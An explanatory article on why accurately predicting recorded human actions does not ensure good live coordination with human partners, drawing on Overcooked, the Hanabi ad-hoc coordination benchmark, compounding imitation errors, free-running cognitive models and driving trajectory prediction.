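# Static Response Prediction versus Anticipating Human Partners in Live Interaction

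## Two ways to test a model of a human partner

Software that works with people, such as a driving system, a household robot or a partner in a cooperative game, usually relies on a model of what people do. Researchers test such a model either by checking its predictions against recordings of people or by having the software use it with a live person and measuring how well the pair does. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

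In an imaginary kitchen with a single narrow aisle and one recess beside the stove, researchers have recorded many pairs of cooks at work. When two cooks met in the aisle, the one with empty hands nearly always stepped into the recess to let the other through, and a model trained on the recordings predicts that step almost every time. The model then controls one cook while a newcomer plays the other. The newcomer carries a bowl of soup down the aisle, sees the machine-controlled cook approaching and, unsure what it will do, heads for the recess. The model's cook has empty hands, so it heads for the recess too. Only one cook fits, so both stop, and on the next step both try again. The model's move was correct as a prediction about the recorded cooks, but the newcomer still can't get the soup through the aisle.

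### What each test takes in, holds fixed and reports

*Static prediction* means predicting human responses in a record that the model's behaviour cannot alter. The test uses recordings, usually of people playing with other people, split into pairs. Each pair contains everything a player had seen up to some moment and the action that player then took. Engineers also call this *open-loop* evaluation because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. The score is either accuracy (how often the model's top guess was the action the person took) or the cross-entropy defined below. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) name two assumptions behind this kind of test for household robots: that the robot will meet the same spread of situations in use as in its training data, and that the person's goals stay the same whatever the robot does.

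In *live interaction*, or a *closed loop*, the agent acts, the partner responds, and the response changes what the agent faces next. A test of this kind requires an agent, a partner and a starting position. The rules, layout and time limit are fixed, but the course of play is open. The result is a measure of what the pair achieved, such as a game score or a count of errors. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study of the cooking game Overcooked, counts collisions between agent and person per delivery.

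A team score by itself does not show whether the agent helped, since the person might have done better alone. Patel and Chernova therefore compare the sequence of events with the robot present to the one that would occur without it. The robot's contribution is $\Delta V - \Delta C$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals completed and $\Delta C$ is the change in the combined cost of both parties' actions. A robot that puts the bowl where nobody wants it raises the cost, because the person has to fetch it.

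Driving research also uses an intermediate test, in which a simulator moves the car according to the model's output while the surrounding traffic replays its logged path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this non-reactive evaluation and distinguishes it from both open-loop scoring and simulation in which other road users respond.

### The two quantities side by side

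Write $h$ for a history (what a player has seen so far), $a^H$ for the human's action and $a^A$ for the agent's. Let $q(a \mid h)$ be the probability that a model gives to human action $a$ after history $h$. The static test estimates the expected log-loss over situations drawn from human-human records, $D_{HH}$:

$$L(q)=\mathbb{E}_{(h,\,a^{H})\sim D_{HH}}\left[-\log q(a^{H}\mid h)\right]$$

The live test estimates the expected team reward over whole games $\tau$ that the agent and the person produce together. Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are their rules for choosing actions, $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward the team earns at that step:

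$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid \pi_A,\pi_H)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^A_t,a^H_t)\right]$$

Writing out the probability of one game shows where the two differ. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the rules that turn one state into the next,

$$P(\tau\mid\pi_A,\pi_H)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_A(a^A_t\mid h^A_t)\;\pi_H(a^H_t\mid h^H_t)\;\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^A_t,a^H_t)$$

The agent's policy $\pi_A$ is a factor at every step of the second distribution but does not appear in the first. Two people produced $D_{HH}$, so replacing the model does not change any of the situations in it.

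Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that recorded cooks meet face to face in 2% of steps, and that a model gives probability 0.9 to the action taken in ordinary steps but only 0.1 in the meetings. Its average loss on the record is 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 2.303, or about 0.15, which looks excellent. If an agent built on that model then takes a route that brings it face to face with the person in half of all steps, the average loss becomes 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303, or about 1.20. The loss rises even though the model is unchanged, because the situations it is used in differ from those it was trained on. This difference is called *covariate shift*.

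This distinction is an old one in robot learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses $d_{\pi^*}$ for the average distribution of states that an expert visits and $d_{\pi}$ for the one that a learner's own policy $\pi$ produces. Ordinary supervised training minimises the loss over $d_{\pi^*}$, but performance in use depends on the loss over $d_{\pi}$. The paper points out that when the dynamics are complex and unknown, $d_{\pi}$ cannot be computed and can only be sampled by running the policy, during which errors may compound. Similar effects occur outside robotics. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change their own target, such as traffic forecasts that alter traffic.

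*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between observing and intervening. Predicting what usually follows a history, $P(\text{future}\mid h)$, differs from predicting what follows if somebody sets the next action from outside, $P(\text{future}\mid h, do(a))$. An agent choosing its move needs the second prediction. Records can supply it only if they include everything the recorded players based their choices on and enough cases of the action in question. If no empty-handed cook ever stood still in the aisle, the recordings can't show how the cook with the soup would have responded.

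The two distributions coincide in one case, when the agent behaves exactly like the person it replaces and its partner treats it like that person. Even then, $L$ and $J$ measure different things. A perfect copy of a clumsy cook has the lowest possible loss but still delivers less soup than a better cook would.

### Terms for models, training and partners

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a cook's policy might give a 0.9 probability of fetching a dish and a 0.1 probability of waiting when the cook is empty-handed beside a finished soup.

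*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded human actions. The input is the situation and the label is what the person did. If the cooks in the recordings walked to the nearest pot when holding an onion, the clone will mostly do the same.

The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the action the human took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 on the right action gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average. Even the best possible model cannot always reach zero. If people turn left or right on the toss of a coin, it still has a loss of 0.69 each time.

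In *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each move from what the person actually did up to that point, not from its own earlier predictions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score predictions of human moves in the card game Hanabi. If the model predicts a discard but the person gave a hint, the model's next prediction is based on a history that includes the hint.

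An agent that can predict its partner's actions must still choose its own. A cloned policy can play the game itself, acting as a person would, or it can stand in for the partner while another program works out how to play with it. The second use leads to the *best response*, the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner policy: $\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\pi')$ for a fixed $\pi'$. If the partner only carries onions, the best response includes fetching the dishes. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) approximate the best response by treating a behaviour-cloned model as part of the game environment and training an agent there by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

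*Self-play* trains an agent to achieve a high $J(\pi,\pi)$ by pairing it with copies of itself. Two copies might settle on one handling all the onions and the other all the dishes. Such an arrangement can amount to a *convention*, a shared rule for what an action means, which works only if both partners follow it and so can fail with a new partner who doesn't know it.

A *human proxy* is a trained policy that stands in for a person as a test partner. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, trained a clone on each part, and used the second clone as the proxy. An agent trained with the first clone is therefore tested with a partner that is new to it but was made by the same method. The equivalent in conversation is a *simulated user*, a language model prompted or trained to play the human side.

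*Ad-hoc play* is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without prior agreement or joint practice, such as playing cards with a stranger. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines the research problem as building agents that can cooperate "on the fly". Some authors use the term *zero-shot coordination*, but its meaning varies. Dizdarević and colleagues use it for coordination with new partners trained with the same algorithm, whereas an ad-hoc partner can be any agent, including a person.

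Good ad-hoc play requires *anticipation*, which means predicting the partner's next actions early enough to choose one's own accordingly. For example, a cook who sees their partner turn towards the dishes can get an onion instead. If the cook predicts the partner's choice only after both have picked up a dish, the prediction is correct but too late to be useful.

### The rules of Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues based their research version of Overcooked on the commercial video game, keeping only onions, dishes and soups. In a small grid kitchen, players put three onions into a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points, and Carroll and colleagues score agents over 400 steps. At every step, each player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever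 is in front, for example to take an onion from a dispenser or set one down on a counter. Both players act at once, so neither sees the other's choice first. They cannot stand in the same place, according to the participant instructions in *CooT* (2025), another Overcooked study.

The kind of cooperation a game requires depends on its layout, and five layouts recur in the literature. Cramped Room is a tight shared space where players easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, both players move around a loop and have to settle who goes which way. In Forced Coordination, neither player can complete a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players can use the less obvious strategy of passing onions across the counter to avoid walking around it.

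### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players, and four cards in a larger game.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand ("your first and third cards are red"). Players can play a card whether or not they know what it is, hoping it comes next on its stack. The team starts with eight information tokens. Each hint uses one, and discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one, up to the limit of eight. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019)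 calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and rank of every card they need to play.

Each card in a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play. The third mistake ends the game with a score of zero under the published rules and in the research version that Dizdarević and colleagues use. Bard and colleagues note that a lot of earlier research instead gave credit for the cards already played. Averages from the two scoring systems are not comparable, because a team that builds 20 cards and then loses its last life gets 20 points under the earlier research scoring and zero under the published rules.

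### How a living partner differs from a recording

Four differences between the two tests matter, and later sections discuss them in turn. One is that a live partner reacts to the agent. The person in the aisle was responding to the agent coming towards them, and would have moved differently for a different agent.

The partner also learns. After a few rounds, a person may notice which corner the agent carries its soup through and avoid it, so $\pi_H$ can change over a session.

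People also infer intentions from each other's actions and act on those inferences. Bard and colleagues give the example of a Hanabi player who is told only that one card is red. The hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, but the player can reason that a teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint token on it unless it were playable. This reasoning relies on what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends.

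A live partner also keeps moving while the agent computes. In Overcooked, the agent stands idle during that time, and its eventual action is based on an outdated state of the kitchen. Hanabi is turn-based, which removes most of this time pressure, but Bard and colleagues observe that human players draw conclusions even from how long a partner takes to decide.

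## Prediction scores and team scores on one Hanabi leaderboard

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a Hanabi benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues, scores each agent on how well it predicts moves from games between people and how well it plays with a human proxy trained on such games. The proxy reacts to the agent, since its choices depend on everything that has happened in the game. Unlike a person, it doesn't learn from one game to the next.

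### The games and the two tests

The games come from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, all by players who use the H-Group conventions, a written system of rules for giving and reading hints. The players are strong, averaging 23.09 out of 25 points in the two-player games.

The researchers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. In each set, 1,000 games are for training and the rest are for validation. They keep the other games private, including test sets of 858 two-player and 221 three-player games. They released so few because they want to encourage methods that need little human data.

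The released games went unusually well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the selection rule excluded two-player games that scored below 13 or in which the team lost all its lives. The paper's own sample of 425 games from the same site averages 18.52 points, compared with more than 23 for the released games. The release therefore gives a model few examples of a team in trouble to train on.

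To get a team score, entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a single-use key. Their agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies for each player count, through an online interface that keeps the proxies' code private. The games cover all seating orders, and the main result is the mean score.

The prediction test is optional. The agent predicts the moves in the private test games with teacher forcing, and its loss is the average cross-entropy.

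### Building the proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for each player count, starting with behaviour cloning. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the game from turn to turn, to predict each player's next move. After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself. The researchers kept the version with the best team score, which was not necessarily the one with the lowest loss.

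They then improved the clones by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{BC}\,\|\,\pi_{HP}\right)$$

The first term is the loss of independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone $\pi_{BC}$ and the proxy $\pi_{HP}$, which is zero when the two give every move the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the four proxies use values from 0.1 to 0.3. The full procedure is called human-data-regularised IPPO (HDR-IPPO).

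Self-play without the penalty can make an agent lose the human conventions. One three-player clone scored 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. After further training with $\lambda=0$, its score with the proxies fell to 6.93.

The results for the four finished proxies are as follows. Accuracy is the share of human test moves that match the proxy's first choice.

| Proxy | Players | Self-play score | Gain over its clone | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy | Accuracy |
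|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22.55 | 3.0 | 11.42% | 0.10% | 63% |
| 2 | 2 | 22.97 | 4.0 | 17.70% | 0.04% | 63% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.88 | 15.7 | 75.82% | 0.34% | 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 21.21 | 13.9 | 66.02% | 0.20% | 44% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the zero-score games but lowered average prediction accuracy from 67% to 63% with two players and from 51% to 44% with three. Matching the exact move is a strict standard, since a Hanabi player often has several sensible options. In the two-player games, the person's move was among the proxy's top two choices 82% of the time and among its top four 95% of the time.

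The proxies also give hints about as often as people do. When a hint token was available, people in the two-player games used it on 47% of turns, compared with 45% and 48% for the two proxies. The researchers also reviewed one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions.

All these checks compare the proxies with recordings or other software. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the "ultimate validation" would be direct play with people, which they leave to future work. Direct play matters because good results between programs don't necessarily carry over to play with humans, as *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier Hanabi studies.

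Good average accuracy can also hide the loss of rare moves. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clone on 1,700 of the released games and looked at plays that immediately follow a colour hint about a different card. Experienced players use such hints to tell a partner to play a card that the hint did not touch. In their own sample of human games, these plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. The clone's plays failed about as often as the literal content would predict. The clone did reproduce the most common use of colour hints. The rarer plays make up only about 1% of plays in the released games, so getting them wrong hardly affects average accuracy. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's proxies, which learned from far more games and may have kept the rarer moves.

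### Seven agents with both scores

Dizdarević and colleagues report both scores for seven two-player agents:

- **BC** is a behaviour clone trained on the small released dataset.
- **HDR-IPPO** uses the same procedure as the proxies, but with the small dataset.
- **BR-BC** is a best response to the small-data clone, trained by the method of Carroll and colleagues.
- **IPPO** learns by ordinary self-play, without human data.
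- **OP**, or other-play, is a form of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions, such as treating one colour as special.
- **FCP**, or fictitious co-play, trains an agent with 144 partners, made up of four snapshots from each of 36 self-play runs.
- **OBL**, or off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed, known policy had produced them.

The table ranks the agents from best to worst on each measure. The last two columns give $d$, the difference between an agent's two ranks, and $d^2$.

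| Agent | Team score | Prediction loss | Team rank | Prediction rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL | 21.04 | 1.33 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| BR-BC | 19.41 | 10.82 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| OP | 13.91 | 7.81 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 0.96 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| IPPO | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| BC | 2.12 | 0.86 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

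Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences add up to 68, so with $n=7$ agents,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 68}{7\times 48}\approx -0.21$$

Six three-player agents have both a team score and a prediction loss. From best to worst team score, they are HDR-IPPO (14.03 points, loss 0.80), OP (12.87, 6.40), BR-BC (11.89, 29.89), FCP (11.55, 5.97), IPPO (6.34, 8.60) and BC (3.31, 0.70). Their squared rank differences are 1, 4, 9, 1, 0 and 25, which sum to 40. The Spearman rank correlation is therefore $1-240/210$, or about −0.14.

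Neither correlation is evidence of a negative relationship. At the 5% level, a rank correlation is statistically significant only beyond about ±0.79 with seven agents and ±0.89 with six. The negative sign also depends on a single agent, BC. Without it, the two-player correlation becomes +0.26 and the three-player correlation +0.50. The agents are also not independent, since HDR-IPPO and BR-BC both start from the clone. The table does show that a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee a good partner, and that a good partner can have a very high loss.

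### The best predictor and the best response

BC has the lowest loss because it is trained to minimise it. Yet it averages only 2.12 points with the proxies, with a median of zero. Covariate shift is one likely cause of these low scores.

The small dataset also contributes. BC is the best of the seven predictors, but all of them are rather weak, and BC's first choice matches the human move only 46% of the time. More data improved both prediction and play. The clones that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on the full collection reach 67%, with a loss of 0.48 instead of 0.87 (the average over three training runs), and they scored about 19 points with copies of themselves before any reinforcement learning.

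BR-BC, by contrast, has the second-best team score but the second-worst loss. Its loss of 10.82 corresponds to giving the human player's move a probability of about one in 50,000. Spreading the probability evenly over the 20 possible moves would give a loss of no more than 3.0. BR-BC still matches the human player's move about 25% of the time, far more often than random guessing would.

These figures are compatible because cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards BR-BC for finding the move that earns the most points with the clone, and BR-BC may give that move nearly all the probability. The training doesn't reward it for keeping some probability on other moves a person might make. If the person chooses one of those, the loss is very large, even if both moves were good.

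### What the prediction loss leaves out

The main limitation of the comparison is that the loss measures how well an agent's own policy imitates people. It compares the person's move with what the agent would do in the same seat, so an agent could forecast its partner perfectly and still get a very high loss if it chose a different kind of move for itself. The correlations above therefore concern whether agents that play like people make good partners, not whether agents that can forecast people do.

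BR-BC trained with the clone, the best predictor in the table, as its model of a human. The loss of 10.82 is for the policy BR-BC learned in response, and the challenge does not separately test what an agent expects its partner to do.

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone of the full dataset. This result is more relevant to forecasting because it allows a comparison between the clone's quality and the score of the agent trained on it.

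| Players | Data for the clone | Clone's loss | Team score of the best response | Loss of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Released games | 0.87 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| 2 | Full dataset | 0.48 | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| 3 | Released games | 0.70 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| 3 | Full dataset | 0.54 | 18.80 | 7.53 |

With both two and three players, the better model of people produced the better partner, although the best response trained with that model imitated people poorly. Two comparisons can't establish a general rule. They also favour the full-data agents, because the proxies began as clones of the same dataset and are likely to resemble the full-data clone that such an agent practises with.

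### Doing well on both measures

An agent can both imitate well and play well. The two-player proxies average 22.76 points with a loss of 0.54, both better than any of the seven agents. Adding them to the ranking as an eighth entry would raise the two-player correlation from −0.21 to +0.19. They have an advantage, though, because 22.76 is also the average of their self-play scores, and no other entrant plays with such familiar partners. They also learned from about a hundred times as many games as the HDR-IPPO agent in the table, which was trained by the same procedure but scored only 12.76.

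In a more controlled comparison, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight two-player agents from one clone, varying only the penalty weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$, the agent matched 33% of human test moves, had a loss of 7.39 and coordinated badly with the original clone. Accuracy was 57% and loss 0.73 at $\lambda=0.08$, compared with 63% and 0.55 at $\lambda=0.20$. The agents with weights of 0.08 or more also worked well with the clone, so imitation and coordination improved together over this range.

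Self-play scores peaked at 23.42 with $\lambda=0.13$. The agent with $\lambda=0.70$ had the lowest loss of the eight agents, 0.47, but it scored zero in 113 of its 5,000 self-play games. The agent with $\lambda=0.20$ never scored zero in self-play. Keeping the agent too close to the clone seems to have preserved some of the clone's weaknesses.

### Language models and newer results

The original leaderboard includes one language model, DeepSeek-R1, which dates from early 2025. In two-player games, it scored 5.43 when given the state of the game and 9.91 when also given a description of the H-Group conventions. In three-player games, it scored 14.38 and 14.62, ahead of every other agent limited to the released data. Each result comes from 100 games instead of 1,000, and DeepSeek-R1 did not take the prediction test. The printed three-player prompt also misstates the rules, giving the team three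 hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives.

Scores for the same model vary widely with the test conditions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, each playing with copies of itself. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in the two-player games, while an earlier benchmark had reported 6. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing the last life, so their scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

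More recent models do much better with the challenge's proxies. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write a program that plays Hanabi, test it in self-play and revise it for up to two hours. The finished program then played without further help from the model. Without a description of the conventions, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.34 points with the two-player proxies, compared with 18.60 for programs by Claude Opus 5 and 17.02 for programs by GPT-6 Astra. OBL scored 19.70 in the same tests.

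The best result, 21.75, came from a neural network that Chirra and colleagues trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program. GPT-6 Astra wrote that program after being given the H-Group conventions in writing. The proxies were built in a similar way, but with a clone of human moves in place of the program.

These scores can't be added directly to the earlier table. In the newer study, the proxies average 23.80 when paired with themselves, compared with 22.76 in the original, and OBL scores 19.70 instead of 21.04. Chirra and colleagues also don't report prediction losses, so their agents can't be included in the correlation.

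Their study shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of test partner. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow basic H-Group conventions. OBL scored only 5.19 with it. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without the written conventions and 20.25 with them. With the challenge's proxies, the written conventions lowered the programs' average from 19.34 to 18.17. The bot and the proxies are both meant to resemble players from the same community, yet OBL is among the best partners for the proxies and among the worst for the bot. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

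*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested how well a best response to a clone played with people. They played two-player Hanabi with unfamiliar partners under random usernames, so they didn't know which were AI agents. The best response and a second agent that was kept close to human play both outscored human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The groups were small and the margins of error large, but the agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts did best with other experts.

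## How acting on a prediction changes what must be predicted

Covariate shift, one likely reason for the Hanabi clone's low team score, can arise whenever an agent acts on its own predictions. In the kitchen with the narrow aisle, it might happen like this:

1. The model predicts that the cook carrying soup will wait at the end of the aisle, as recorded cooks usually did.
2. The agent acts on the prediction and walks in.
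3. The person has already set off, so the two meet halfway. The person stops and takes a step back.
4. The agent must now predict what someone holding soup does after backing away from a partner in mid-aisle. The recordings contain hardly any such moments, because the recorded partners rarely walked in.

The last prediction is likely to be worse than the first because the agent is now standing where recorded players seldom stood, and the person is responding to what the agent did. The agent's position would be unfamiliar even if the person ignored it. Acting on the last prediction may lead somewhere even less familiar.

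### How errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do to a policy that copies an expert. Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and that the task lasts $T$ steps. Until its first error, the policy is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that the first error falls on step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back, and all $T-t+1$ steps from then on go wrong. Adding up over the possible times of the first error gives

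$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le \epsilon T^2$$

An error rate of 1% over 60 steps shows the effect. If each error spoiled only its own step, about 0.6 steps would go wrong in an average run. If the policy cannot recover, step $t$ goes right only when the policy has made no error up to and including that step, so the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{60}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 15.2$$

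That is a quarter of the run. Doubling the length to 120 steps more than triples the number, to about 51.

Recovering from an error by luck doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006), whose formula fits a process in which each new error switches the model between right and wrong. With the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 13 wrong steps.

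Mistakes do much less harm when they can be reliably corrected. Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert can always recover from a single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, the policy's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With $u=3$ and the same 1% rate, the limit is 1.8. Players may lose only a few steps to a collision in Overcooked, but nobody can undo a third wrong play in Hanabi, which is why some of the clone's games ended with zero points.

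Later theory makes cloning look less fragile. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall in reward for clones trained with log-loss can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The proof assumes that the expert follows one rule throughout the task, that this rule always gives the same action in the same situation, and that the model can represent it exactly.

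People seldom meet these conditions. A cook may step left one time and right the next, or remember something missing from the model's inputs. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary their choices, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless recovery is possible.

### Collecting data with the current agent

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose collecting data in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with a policy trained on the expert's recordings. The policy performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains the next policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. The number of rounds required in the theory grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

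Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier approaches in both. A person supplied the correct actions for the racing game, and a planning program supplied them for Mario. The program can label as many situations as the method needs.

Models of human partners lack data on how people respond to this particular agent. To supply it, people have to play with each new version of the agent, or look at situations from its games and say what they would have done. Ten rounds with 20 people playing for half an hour each would take 100 hours, and the early rounds would record responses to outdated versions of the agent. Foster and colleagues note that this kind of access to an expert "can be costly or infeasible in many applications".

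Simulation can replace some of this work. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) let a driving model control a simulated car for two seconds at a time, so that the model's own errors carried the car off the recorded path. They then trained the model, without human labeling, to return to that path. Compared with training on recordings alone, this cut collisions by up to 27.0% on one dataset and 79.5% at the busy junctions in another.

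In that study, a network trained on recordings generates the movements of some of the simulated road users. A car can therefore learn to correct its own drift with this method, but what it learns about other people's reactions is only as accurate as the network's predictions. Yadav and Meisen also ran their final tests with replayed traffic, so those tests don't show how real drivers would respond.

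### Models of recorded choices running on their own

Errors can also accumulate when a model simulates a person making a series of choices. Teacher forcing prevents this by always supplying the person's true history. In a *free-running* simulation, the model's own choices go into the history instead, so an odd choice affects all the later ones.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference with a gambling task. One of two options usually pays out, but the odds reverse halfway through, and participants have to notice and switch. If a participant picks the first option for 55 trials and the second for the next 45, a model that simply repeats the participant's previous choice gets 98 of the 99 predictable choices right, missing only the switch. If the same model ran freely, with its own choices as input, it would pick the first option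 forever.

The main subject of *Centaur* (2024) is a much more capable model of the same name. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's average loss on participants who were not in the training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Centaur's loss corresponds to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64%, and Llama's to about 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which they were available.

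Namazova and colleagues then tested Centaur both ways on three tasks:

- **Reversal learning** is the gambling task above, with payout chances of 80% and 20% that swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. Running freely, though, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched at all.
- **The horizon task** also offers two options, but people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur's predictions were about as good as a specialised model's. Its free-running choices didn't show this effect, nor did they improve over the trials as people's did.
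- **Wisconsin card sorting** asks people to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this task. It did worse than a specialised model on both tests, and it made far more errors than people do.

The reversal result is striking because the better predictor was the worse simulator. But a simple learning formula, not people, generated the choices that the models had to predict in that task. The result therefore shows that a model can be better at prediction but worse at simulation, but it doesn't directly measure how closely the models resemble humans. The other two tasks used human data.

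The horizon result also conflicts with the original paper. Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in the same task and found that it earned and explored about as much as people did. They compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues measured the share of best choices on each trial. The different measures may explain some of the disagreement, but neither paper resolves it.

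Both papers call free-running simulation "open-loop" because the model runs without correction from human data. In driving research, the term means nearly the opposite.

These tasks had no partner, so Centaur's departures from human behaviour cannot be due to someone reacting to it. They still matter for partner models, because a human proxy playing with an agent has to continue from its own earlier choices. A good score under teacher forcing, where the model is given the person's actual earlier choices, doesn't show that it will keep behaving like a person when it runs freely.

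### Prediction error and driving quality

The best measurements of the gap come from driving research. Many self-driving systems use one module to forecast the paths of nearby road users and another, the *planner*, to choose the car's path based on those forecasts. Researchers usually score a forecast by its displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this error for eight predictors, both on recordings and in use. The recordings came from SUMMIT, a traffic simulator. The researchers then used each predictor to forecast for a car in the same simulator, where the other road users reacted to the car. Because both tests used the same simulated traffic, differences between real and artificial drivers can't explain a mismatch between the two results.

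The test was repeated with two planners. RVO avoids collisions over a short time ahead and treats each forecast as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' responses. Driving quality was an average of scores for safety, speed and comfort, with safety based on how often the car came within a metre of another road user.

Prediction error on the recordings did not correlate reliably with driving quality for either planner. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving, but Tran and colleagues consider this trend statistically unreliable. Error measured inside the simulator, while the predictor was in use, correlated strongly with driving quality.

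Tran and colleagues call the difference between the two settings the *dynamics gap*, and they attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to it with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages are based on correlation coefficients, where −1 would be a perfect match between low error and good driving. With RVO, the correlation for recorded error was 1.00 away from −1, and measuring error in the loop reduced that distance by 0.77. With DESPOT, it reduced a distance of 1.65 by 1.16. The correlation therefore appears to have moved from about zero to −0.77 with RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT.

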